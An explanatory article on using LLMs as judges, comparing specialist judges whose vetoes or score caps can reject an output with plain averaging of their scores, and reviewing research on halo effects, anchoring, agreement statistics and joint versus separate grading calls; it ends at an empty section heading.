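# Specialist LLM judges with vetoes and score caps, compared with averaging their scores

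## What an LLM judge does and how its work can be divided

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade an output, usually one that another model wrote. Developers use LLM judges to compare models, to filter training data and to produce the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs. Human graders remain the standard for this work, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another.

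A developer can ask a single judge for one overall score, or split the job among several judges that each grade one quality, such as accuracy, privacy or tone. With several judges, the developer must then decide how to combine their scores into one verdict. A common method is to average them, which allows compensation: a high score for one quality makes up for a low score for another. The alternative is a rule under which a serious failure on one quality either rejects the output (a veto) or limits its final score to a stated maximum (a cap).

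### What a judge receives and returns

In *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write judging as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, each C is a candidate output and R is the result. The judge grades a single candidate on its own and compares two or more with each other. The result can be a score, a ranking or a selection of the best candidates. Scores are the most common, and a developer has to combine them when several judges grade the same output.

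The judge also needs something to grade against. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a second input and writes ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output under evaluation, ŷ is the verdict, and C now stands for the context, which includes the instructions, a reference answer if there is one, and perhaps some graded examples. A judge of this basic kind cannot look anything up. If the company's refund policy is missing from C, a judge checking a support reply's accuracy can rely only on what the model learned in training. So splitting the work among judges also means deciding which documents each one gets.

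The prompt can be very short. In the example from *Judges*, a documentation page from the French AI company Mistral, the model is told to return a single integer from 0 to 5 for how helpful and on-topic an answer is. Because the integer combines two qualities, it does not show which one lowered the score. Comet's *G-Eval* describes a fuller procedure. The developer supplies a task introduction, the evaluation criteria and the text to grade. The model first drafts its own evaluation steps, then returns an integer from 0 to 10 and a reason for the score. The software divides the integer by 10.

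Most serious grading prompts contain a rubric. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a software framework for rubric-based grading, defines a rubric as a set of criteria and descriptions of the performance levels. A holistic rubric yields one overall score, while an analytic rubric scores each criterion independently. A single level of a holistic rubric can combine several criteria. In a template from Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation*, a summary earns 5 out of 5 if it follows instructions, sticks to its source, and is concise and fluent.

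*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) takes a highly analytic approach. For this benchmark, 182 finance and legal professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria. Each criterion had to cover exactly one aspect, be true or false of a given answer, and not repeat another criterion, so that an answer would not lose points twice for the same mistake. The experts gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10. The lowest weights went to errors that make a response "fundamentally invalid, harmful, or unethical", but even these errors only deduct points and don't automatically reject the response.

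A criterion is a single checkable requirement, such as "states the correct refund period". A dimension is a whole quality, such as accuracy, and may contain many criteria. A developer can have a judge grade all dimensions in one request (a joint call) or send one request for each (separate calls). A specialist judge grades only one dimension. The same model can serve as all the specialists, with a different prompt for each. One reason to separate them is the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects the scores for the others.

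### Checking a judge against human labels

The standard way to check a judge is to have people label a sample of outputs and compare the judge's labels with theirs. Suppose reviewers read 100 customer-support replies and find that 10 disclose private data. A judge grades the same 100 replies and flags 8.

| | Judge flags the reply | Judge passes the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found a disclosure | 6 | 4 | 10 |
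| Reviewers found none | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The judge's accuracy is the share of its labels that match: (6 + 88) / 100, or 94%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are really faulty, 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of faulty replies that the judge flagged, 6 out of 10, or 0.60. Accuracy barely reflects the judge's two false alarms and four missed disclosures, since a judge that never flagged anything would still reach 90%.

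Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that two raters would reach by chance. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula as κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, the reviewers flag 10% of replies and the judge flags 8%, so by chance they would both flag 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008 of the replies and both pass 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828. That makes pₑ 0.836. The observed agreement is 0.94, so κ = (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.63. Kappa is 0 for the judge that never flags anything.

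F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.67 for finding the faulty replies and 0.97 for finding the clean ones, labelled "no disclosure". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.82, so the rare faulty replies count as much as the common clean ones.

The choice of agreement statistic can decide whether a judge passes. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of machine-written situation reports, set a bar of 0.7 for agreement with human labels without naming the statistic. All four of its judges cleared the bar on raw agreement, but only one did on kappa. Another of the four had a kappa of 0.762 on reports by professionals and 0.470 on reports by machines, which is worrying because LLM judges mostly grade machine text. Kappa can also mislead when one label is very rare. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*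 (2026), some measures had high raw agreement but a kappa of 0 because one rater had given every response the same label. The researchers read kappa alongside the actual disagreements, which seems right for privacy breaches and other rare faults.

No fixed value of kappa marks a good judge, because people do not agree perfectly either. In PRBench, GPT-4.1 reached an average kappa of 0.605 with two experts, while the experts reached 0.589 with each other. The experts scored higher on macro-F1, with 0.813 against GPT-4.1's 0.802. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable model behaviour, found a kappa of 0.71 between judge and annotators and 0.76 between pairs of annotators. Such comparisons can make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested judges on summaries of code and found that pooling several people's labels into one hides their disagreement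 and often makes a judge appear to match or surpass humans.

The check on specialist judges has to cover each dimension, because a judge can be passable on one and poor on another. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. The judge's kappa with human raters was 0.400 for groundedness (whether an answer rests on the retrieved documents) but only 0.144 for correctness, where it was more generous than the people. The judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) erred in the other direction. They agreed with 89–98% of the rubric violations that human annotators had found, but were stricter than the experts overall. A single agreement figure would not show this combination of high recall and many false alarms.

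Scores on a scale need a variant of kappa, called weighted kappa, that treats a near miss as a smaller error than a distant one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used three judges, one for each of its scores, and checked each against labels from five experts. On a five-level score, the judge matched the experts exactly on 66.7% of items and came within one level on 98.5%, and its weighted kappa was 0.84. The other two judges had kappas of 0.77 and 0.82. Correlation is a weaker test, because a judge that always scores two points too low still correlates perfectly with the humans. Of the 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 passed a correlation threshold of 0.80, and 27 of those reached the top tier on kappa.

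### Juries and specialists

Several judges can share the work in two ways, though the terms for them often overlap. One is a jury, in which several models answer the same question about the same output. Verga and colleagues introduced such a panel in 2024, with three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each graded every answer independently. The researchers pooled right-or-wrong verdicts by what they call max voting, and scores from 1 to 5 by averaging. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human judgements, measured by kappa, was 0.763, against 0.627 for GPT-4 alone. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its figure to 0.725. The panel was meant to dilute the biases of any one model, including the tendency to favour its own writing.

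Averaging suits a jury because the three scores are estimates of the same quantity, and where the models err in different directions, their errors partly cancel. TruLens' *LLM Jury*, the documentation of another evaluation library, describes software that calls the same grading method on every model in the panel and takes the mean by default. However, agreement among the members is poor evidence that they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that having a model clarify a rubric brought five judges closer to one another but no closer to human raters.

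Specialist judges assess different qualities, so one can give a response a 9 for tone and another can give it a 1 for privacy without either being wrong. When a jury of judges scores the same quality, averaging reduces the noise in their scores. Averaging specialists' scores instead determines how much good tone can make up for a breach of privacy, which is a decision about values. Evidence that juries beat single judges therefore doesn't support averaging across specialists.

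Giving judges different roles does not make them specialists. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) paired a "Strict Judge" with a "Lenient Judge", let each read the other's scores and reasons, and averaged their final scores. Both used the same rubric, so they formed a jury whose members differed only in how strict they were told to be. In their survey, You and colleagues similarly do not count repeating the same overall scoring under new persona names as a division of labour. They contrast this with Multi-Agent Verification, which gives each verifier a different aspect of the output to check and sums the approvals.

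### A plain average in practice

Comet, a company that makes tools for evaluating AI systems, uses the word "jury" for both arrangements. Its tutorial *LLM Juries for Evaluation* builds a jury in the strict sense, giving three models the same prompt about factual accuracy. The ready-made metric in Comet's Opik library, documented in *LLM Juries*, instead takes a list of judges. The documented example has one for hallucination (made-up facts), one for compliance with regulations and one for helpfulness. Opik runs each judge independently and returns the equally weighted average of their scores. It keeps the individual scores as metadata, so a developer can still find a low one, but a low score has no effect on the result beyond reducing the average.

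The documented combination also mixes scales that run in opposite directions. According to Comet's *Hallucination*, that judge returns 1.0 when it detects a hallucination and 0.0 otherwise. High scores are also bad on the compliance judge. In Comet's *LLM Judge Presets*, the claim that a pill cures diabetes in a week scores 0.97. High scores are good for helpfulness, where a polite but unhelpful refusal scores 0.3. The documentation mentions no step that reverses a scale before averaging. Without one, a reply that is invented, non-compliant and useless would get (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67, while a truthful, compliant and helpful one would get 0.33. A developer can fix this by subtracting the first two scores from 1. Even then, compliance would count for only a third of the average, whereas Comet's *Compliance risk* recommends the same judge for gating answers in finance, healthcare and law,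 which means stopping bad ones before they reach a user.

### Specialists, limits, rules and an adjudicator

The main alternative to such an average has four parts. Specialist judges each grade one dimension. Negative constraints are instructions about what a judge must not assess, and they keep each specialist to its own dimension. A combining rule determines what happens when a dimension fails. An adjudicator, which can be a program or another model, applies the rule to the specialists' findings and issues the final score.

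All four parts appear in *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), a study of essay grading. Three specialist agents each graded one aspect of the essay, under constraints such as "Ignore grammar". A fourth model, the Chairman, received their reports and scores. Its prompt contained a veto, which made the final score 1 if any specialist gave a 1, and a cap, which limited the final score to 2 or 3 if any specialist gave a 2. The study compared this system with a single agent grading alone. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of dividing the work, which would require a third system that averages the same specialists' scores.

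The parts can also be separated in practice. A developer can apply a veto to the scores from one joint call, or average the scores of well-constrained specialists.

### Two support replies

An invented example makes the difference concrete. A company uses a language model to answer customers, and four specialist judges grade each reply from 0 to 10 for accuracy, privacy, completeness and tone. On all four scales 10 is best. Two candidate replies to the same customer receive these scores:

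| | Accuracy | Privacy | Completeness | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Reply B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Reply A is correct, thorough and friendly, but it discloses another customer's data. Reply B is mediocre in all three respects but discloses no such data. A beats B on three of the four dimensions, but the company could safely send only B.

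## How scores for different qualities run together in one judge

The main reason to split the grading is that a judge asked about several qualities may not measure them separately. Suppose a single judge grades Reply A, which should score 1 for privacy and 9 for each of the other three qualities. If the reply's good qualities lead the judge to give it 5 for privacy, the average rises only from 7 to 8, but a veto on scores of 2 or below no longer rejects the reply. Vetoes and score caps therefore need a judge that can give a low score to an otherwise good answer. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, warn that without independent scores, an evaluation on several dimensions may effectively collapse into a single overall score.

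Researchers have described three ways in which one judge's scores for different qualities can run together. In the halo effect, the judge's impression of one quality, or of the whole answer, influences its scores for other qualities. In anchoring, a score the judge has already written pulls later scores in the same reply towards it. A judge may also replace the prompt's definition of a quality with its own, which may overlap with other qualities. Scoring each quality in a separate call removes the earlier scores that cause anchoring, but each judge still reads the whole answer, so a halo effect remains possible.

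### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. He had found that army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities, such as intelligence and leadership, were too closely correlated to be independent judgements.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5. They used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries with human ratings for coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance. For most pairs of qualities, GPT-3.5's scores correlated much more strongly with each other than the human scores did. Its scores for one quality sometimes matched the human ratings for another quality better than the human ratings for the quality it was supposed to grade.

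To test whether one quality affected the scores for another, the researchers took 1,000 texts and had GPT-4 write 18 altered versions of each. Each alteration damaged one quality and, as far as possible, left unrelated ones alone. One summary, for example, says that Brian considers other tablet brands better than Apple. The altered version says he considers Apple the best, which is false but grammatical. Forty annotators checked a sample to confirm which qualities each change should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and altered texts on 11 qualities, one at a time. The table shows the average drop in GPT-3.5's scores for three of the alterations and four of the qualities.

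| Alteration | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |
| Invented extra sentence | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The conflicting facts lowered the grammar score almost as much as the contradiction score. The invented sentence barely affected these four scores, though it lowered the score for non-hallucination, its target, by 1.01. The spillover therefore depends on the kind of fault. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the others unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically for grading, did worst on both.

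This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the two versions of a text differ mainly in one quality. Anchoring cannot explain the result, since GPT-3.5 scored each quality separately. But the researchers inspected only a sample of GPT-4's alterations, so some may have done more damage than intended. All three judges are also old models.

### Anchoring and the order of criteria

A language model writes each part of its reply based on the text before it, which in a joint call includes the scores it has already given. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to score SummEval summaries from 1 to 10 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single reply. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human scores. The researchers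 attribute this to anchoring, but a halo effect could produce the same figure.

Their second experiment separates the two better. They had GPT-3.5 score the same four qualities in one reply but moved coherence from first place to second, third and fourth. The rank correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' went from 0.400 to 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368. The summaries and qualities stayed the same, so the score's position seems to be the cause. The fall is small, though, and slightly uneven.

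*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the order of the criteria more thoroughly, with six open-weight judges from the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Gemma families. The judges scored 96 stories on six criteria and 400 summaries on four, always with all the criteria in one call. The researchers rotated the list of criteria forwards and backwards so that each criterion appeared equally often in every position, which took 12 orders for the stories and 8 for the summaries. They tested each judge on each criterion, and the score depended on the criterion's position in 58 of the 60 tests.

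On a five-point scale, the average score gap between a criterion's best and worst positions in the prompt ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the dataset. The largest single gap was 0.80, for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B had a gap of 0.79. Rearranging the prompt could therefore be enough to move a reply across a veto's threshold.

Averaging over several orders helps somewhat. Xu and colleagues compared this with repeating one fixed order the same number of times, so both methods used equal computation. Varying the order significantly improved the correlation with human scores in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The biggest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, from 0.201 to 0.290. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones.

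An order effect doesn't have to come from anchoring. A judge might be stricter with whichever criterion comes last, regardless of its earlier scores. The choice of criteria can also matter. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when a judge scores several criteria in one call, its verdict on one criterion changes depending on which others are in the request, even though the response stays the same.

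### The judge's own definition of a quality

A developer may define coherence as the logical connection between sentences, but the model has also learned a meaning for the word from its training data. If that meaning includes good grammar, the model's coherence scores will partly reflect grammar, however carefully the prompt defines the two qualities.

Hu and colleagues tested this with five descriptions of each quality, from little more than its name to a full definition with an explanation of every score. GPT-3.5 graded in almost the same way with all five. It still overreacted to bad grammar and contradictions when the prompt contained no criterion at all. The researchers conclude that these reactions are part of how the model evaluates text by default. Definitions did help with unfamiliar terms such as "non-hallucination", and the scores for different qualities became more alike as the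 descriptions became shorter.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more drastic test. The researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 conversations sampled from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, and left the conversations and responses unchanged. A judge that follows the criterion should then reverse its verdict, but the judge did so for only 16.8% of the responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. Any imperfect reversals they missed would make the judge look worse than it was.

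The numbers assigned to rubric levels can also influence a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels without changing their descriptions, and this affected every judge at least somewhat. This is a risk for sets of judges like Comet's, where a high score is good on one scale and bad on another.

### Separate scores and the overall verdict

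A developer can ask one judge to score each quality separately and let it decide how to combine the scores into an overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined this approach on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Each of four judges compared every answer with one from a baseline model. In a single reply, the judge rated the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

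The researchers' first measure, schematic adherence, is the extent to which the five scores account for the overall verdict. They fitted the formula

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

where o is the overall score, each f is the score on one criterion, each β after the first is the weight of that criterion, and ε is the part the formula cannot explain. The fit is R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)², where ô is the formula's prediction and ō is the mean overall score. An R² of 1 means that the five scores fully determine the verdict. A second formula added squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way, and the researchers kept the better fit.

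Even so, the formulas left unexplained 26.2% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 44.6% in GPT-3.5 Turbo's. For QwQ-32B, the unexplained share was 51.9% when the judge reasoned before answering and about 60% when it did not. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 70.8% with reasoning and 87.4–90.5% without.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task, whereas the formulas use the same weights for every task. A judge that sensibly gave correctness more weight in a maths question than in a poem would therefore add to the unexplained variance. The software also recorded a tie whenever it could not extract a rating from the reply, which happened for about 13–17% of DeepSeek's ratings in the runs without reasoning. GPT-4o-mini had almost no such failures, so they cannot account for its 26.2%. In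 any case, a developer who wants known weights or a firm veto cannot assume that a judge's overall verdict applies them.

The second measure, psychometric validity, concerns whether the five criteria capture five different things. It is the average of three components:

- Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the scores for one criterion are consistent across questions.
- A cross-loading ratio, which is high when a criterion is tied mainly to its own underlying factor and only weakly to the others.
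- One minus the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which divides the correlation between different criteria by the correlation within each criterion.

In one setting, the rank correlation between criteria, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93 for most pairs, even though the prompt explicitly told the judges not to mix criteria. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the five scores had become nearly a single score.

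### Why correlated scores do not prove a halo

The models compared in that setting ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A tiny model's answers are likely to be less correct, less complete and worse written than GPT-4's. Even a perfect judge would therefore produce strongly correlated scores, so some of the 0.93 must reflect real differences between the models.

Comparing the judge's correlations with those in human scores helps, but human raters have halos too. A better test looks at answers whose qualities differ. Li and Chaturvedi built a measure called CorrGap on this idea. For a summary judged on relevance, it works as follows:

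1. Convert the human scores to percentiles, and take the distance between the summary's relevance percentile and the mean of its percentiles on the other dimensions.
2. Among summaries with the same human relevance score, put the half with the larger distances in one group and the rest in another.
3. Calculate the correlation between the judge's relevance scores and the human ones in each group.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two correlations.

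A judge whose relevance scores depend only on relevance should do about equally well in both groups, giving a CorrGap near zero. A judge with a halo effect should do worse on the summaries whose qualities differ. Splitting the summaries within each human score gives both groups a similar spread of relevance scores, so general quality cannot produce the gap by itself.

The researchers checked the measure on FactScore, which breaks a summary into small facts and tests each against the source, so style has little chance to affect its scores. Its CorrGap for consistency was between 5.0 and 5.9 with three different models (correlations are multiplied by 100), and none of these gaps was statistically significant. A general-purpose judge that analysed the summary before scoring it had significant gaps of 12.0 to 22.4 with the same models. Across four tasks, most of the judges and settings showed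 a dependence between dimensions, even though the judges scored one dimension at a time. This sometimes shows in the written reasoning. When asked only about relevance, Llama 3.3 70B criticised a summary for being "somewhat disjointed", which is a matter of coherence.

### Comparison with trained human raters

If people also have halos, it matters whether LLM judges have larger ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined this in a study of essay scoring, with the hypotheses and main analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They gave all five official competency scores in one call and scored every essay three times.

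The raw correlations between a judge's competency scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the human scores. Sunkavalli does not treat these correlations as evidence of halo, because good writers tend to do well on several competencies. Instead, Sunkavalli uses a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score to get a residual. The measure of halo is the correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies, which is positive if, for example, a judge who scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted on argument.

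The judges averaged 0.264. Trained human raters of English essays had 0.00–0.07 on one set and 0.26 on another, for a pooled figure of 0.148. The judges thus exceeded the required margin of 0.10 by only 0.016, and the two groups had graded different essays in different languages. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed:

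| Essay set | Halo in LLM judges | Halo in the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge on either set had a larger halo than the human rater with the larger halo. Sunkavalli still calls the question unresolved. The second comparison was not part of the original plan, and the measure is unstable. The same human raters scored 0.00–0.26 when the model contained only humans and 0.36–0.59 when it also contained the judges. One possible reason is that the judges far outnumbered the humans and so largely determined each essay's estimated quality. A human who consistently disagreed with them about an essay would then appear to have a halo. The case for splitting the work is therefore that LLM judges have a halo and that scoring each competency in a separate call reduced it. It can't rest on the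 judges being worse than trained people in this respect.

### Judges that kept four criteria apart

The best evidence against a general collapse of separate criteria into one score comes from Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, scored all 1,600 SummEval summaries on the four criteria, with a separate prompt for each. The researchers measured how closely the scores for each pair of criteria agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so a low value means that the criteria stay distinct. The average over the six pairs was 0.10 for Gemma, 0.06 for Qwen, 0.05 for expert raters and 0.45 for crowd workers, who came close to giving each summary the same score on all four criteria.

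The difference was also visible inside the models. The researchers identified features of each model's internal activity that tracked the expert ratings. When they repeated this on two halves of the data, the sets of features for the same criterion overlapped by 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen. The sets for different criteria overlapped by only 62% and 40%, respectively.

A judge can separate criteria and still grade them incorrectly. The experts' coherence scores correlated with their relevance scores, and their consistency scores with their fluency scores. Gemma's strongest correlation was between coherence and fluency, while Qwen separated consistency from the other criteria. The median expert fluency score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma matched the experts on only 13% and Qwen on 25%. Such harsh fluency scores can lower the alpha, which falls when one set of scores is generally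 lower than the other, even if the two rise and fall together.

The result is compatible with the correlation of 0.979 that Stureborg and colleagues found on summaries from the same dataset, because their judge was an older model that gave all its scores in one reply, and a correlation ignores differences in level. A low average also doesn't rule out a halo. Li and Chaturvedi tested the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on SummEval, also one dimension at a time, and found a significant CorrGap of 12.0 for consistency. A judge can distinguish its criteria on most summaries and still misjudge those that are good in some respects and bad in another, as Reply A is.

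## Whether a separate judge for each quality grades better

Direct comparisons of joint and separate calls have mixed results. Two mostly favour separate calls, one finds that separate calls make almost no difference or do worse, and one finds differences in both directions that largely cancel out. Some developers still treat the benefit of splitting as established. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), which describes a system with one judge per dimension, calls decomposition "settled prior work".

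"Decomposition" can mean three different changes. Suppose a judge gives each support reply one overall score. The developer could:

1. Write explicit criteria into the prompt and still ask for one overall score.
2. Ask for a verdict on each criterion, all in the same call.
3. Ask about each criterion in a separate call.

Only separate calls create specialist judges. A study that compares one overall score directly with separate calls makes all three changes at once, so any of them could explain an improvement.

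*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on continually trained language models, includes a method for grading legal answers. The method derives criteria from a model answer to each question, then grades precision and recall in two independent workflows. Its grades were much closer to those of four legal experts than the grades from a judge that gave a single rating. But the method introduced the new criteria and the split at the same time, so the result doesn't show that running the workflows independently helped.

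### Explicit criteria within a single call

The Russian company T-Tech tested the first two changes without the third. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from requests to the company's internal language models. The judge, DeepSeek-V3-0324, chose the better of two responses to each request. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, wrote a checklist for each request, covering instruction following, completeness, factual correctness and formatting. The researchers tried four ways of judging, each in a single call, and used kappa to measure agreement with experts.

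| Judging method | Summarisation | Content generation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict, no checklist | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Overall verdict, with the checklist as guidance | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Verdict on each criterion, combined by a fixed rule | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Verdict on each criterion, then the judge's overall verdict | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The checklist helped on both tasks. Asking for a verdict on each criterion then raised kappa from 0.55 to 0.79 on content generation but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.58 on summarisation. The full rise on content generation, from 0.49 to 0.79, is larger than any gain in kappa or accuracy that researchers have reported for separate calls, and it needed no extra calls.

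The fixed rule in the third row contains a veto: a response that fails any objective criterion loses the comparison. The subjective criteria decide the result only when neither response has been ruled out. When the researchers applied this rule to the human annotators' verdicts on the criteria, it reproduced the annotators' overall preferences with a kappa of 0.85 for summarisation and 0.87 for content generation. With the judge's verdicts, it reached only 0.53 and 0.70. The weak point therefore seems to be the judge's verdicts on individual criteria, which specialist judges are meant to improve. Tsymboi and colleagues did not test whether separate calls would improve them.

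Clearer criteria do not always make a judge agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, an editor model rewrote the parts of each rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On the SummEval news summaries, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069, but their rank correlation with the experts changed by only −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On health conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement met the researchers' preset standard for improvement. Just presenting the rubric as a list of sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement among the judges, from 0.577 to 0.556 on SummEval.

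Judges can also agree because they share a format. When each judge in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was about 0.24. A shared rubric structure raised it to about 0.62, and sharing only the dimension names more than doubled the agreement. A developer who tests a new rubric by checking whether several judges agree may therefore be measuring the effect of the shared format. All but one of the comparisons below use human labels.

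### Joint and separate calls in PRIMEAPE

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria the same and varied only how many a judge assessed per call. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses to 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, a human annotator chose which response was more relevant, more natural, more truthful, safer and better overall, with ties allowed, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve LLM judges then made the same five choices, either in one joint call or in five separate calls. They did both with and without writing a rationale before each verdict.

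Macro-F1 here measures agreement with the annotators. It is the average of the F1 scores for "A is better", "B is better" and "tie", on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average change in macro-F1 across the twelve judges.

| Change | Effect on macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Separate instead of joint calls, without rationales | −0.2 |
| Separate instead of joint calls, with rationales | −3.0 |
| Adding rationales to joint calls | +1.4 |
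| Adding rationales to separate calls | −1.5 |

Splitting made practically no difference on average without rationales, but with them it lowered the scores of all twelve judges. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.4 in joint calls without rationales, while answering "tie" every time would have scored 21.3.

Part of the 3-point loss has little to do with judgement, because the researchers counted missing or unreadable verdicts as errors. Three small judges (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini) often produced such verdicts. Asking these three for rationales in joint calls raised their share of readable verdicts by 10.9 percentage points and their macro-F1 by 7.0. Six of the other nine judges got worse, and the averages imply that the nine lost about half a point between them. So rationales helped joint calls mainly by getting small models to produce readable verdicts.

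Unreadable verdicts do not explain the other half of the loss. Adding rationales to separate calls reduced performance by 1.4 to 2.0 points in every group of judges the researchers examined, including groups that excluded the judges that often gave unreadable verdicts.

### Longer reasons and worse verdicts

The judges wrote about twice as much when they considered one criterion at a time, averaging 65.3 words per rationale in separate calls and 32.9 in joint calls. Mikhailov and colleagues compared these rationales with the annotators' own, using a model that estimates whether one text implies another. The longer rationales covered slightly more of the annotators' reasoning (31.1 against 29.4 on a scale of 100). But the annotators' reasoning supported much less of the longer rationales (12.7 against 22.5), so the extra words were mostly points that the annotators had not made.

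This suggests one explanation for the worse verdicts. A judge that has to write at length about truthfulness alone may find small differences between two responses that a person would call equally truthful. Annotators chose "tie" for 72.4% of the truthfulness comparisons, and most judges chose it far less often. In separate calls, rationales also lowered macro-F1 the most for truthfulness, by 4.6 points. Safety fits this explanation less well, because annotators chose "tie" for 94.6% of the comparisons, yet macro-F1 fell by only 1.7 points. The researchers did not vary the length of the rationales independently, so the cause remains uncertain.

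A fluent rationale doesn't show that the judge's verdict is correct. In a check of 390 judge rationales, people read only the rationale and identified which response it favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they inferred that same verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%.

Several features of PRIMEAPE limit what it can show about specialist judges:

- The researchers chose the prompt for each language by its results in joint calls, then adapted it for separate calls. This may have favoured joint calls.
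- One annotator labelled each pair and another person reviewed the labels, so nobody knows how often two annotators would have agreed. Random errors in the labels would tend to shrink the differences between conditions.
- Each judge answered only once, so the study cannot separate small effects from ordinary variation between runs.
- The judges are models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.
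- Annotators preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another in only 225 pairs, or 10.2%. In the remaining pairs, a judge with a halo effect could miss a tie but would rarely choose the wrong response.

The small number of conflicting pairs matters most for vetoes, and a benchmark made up of such pairs could give a different result.

### Newer judges on whole rubrics and single criteria

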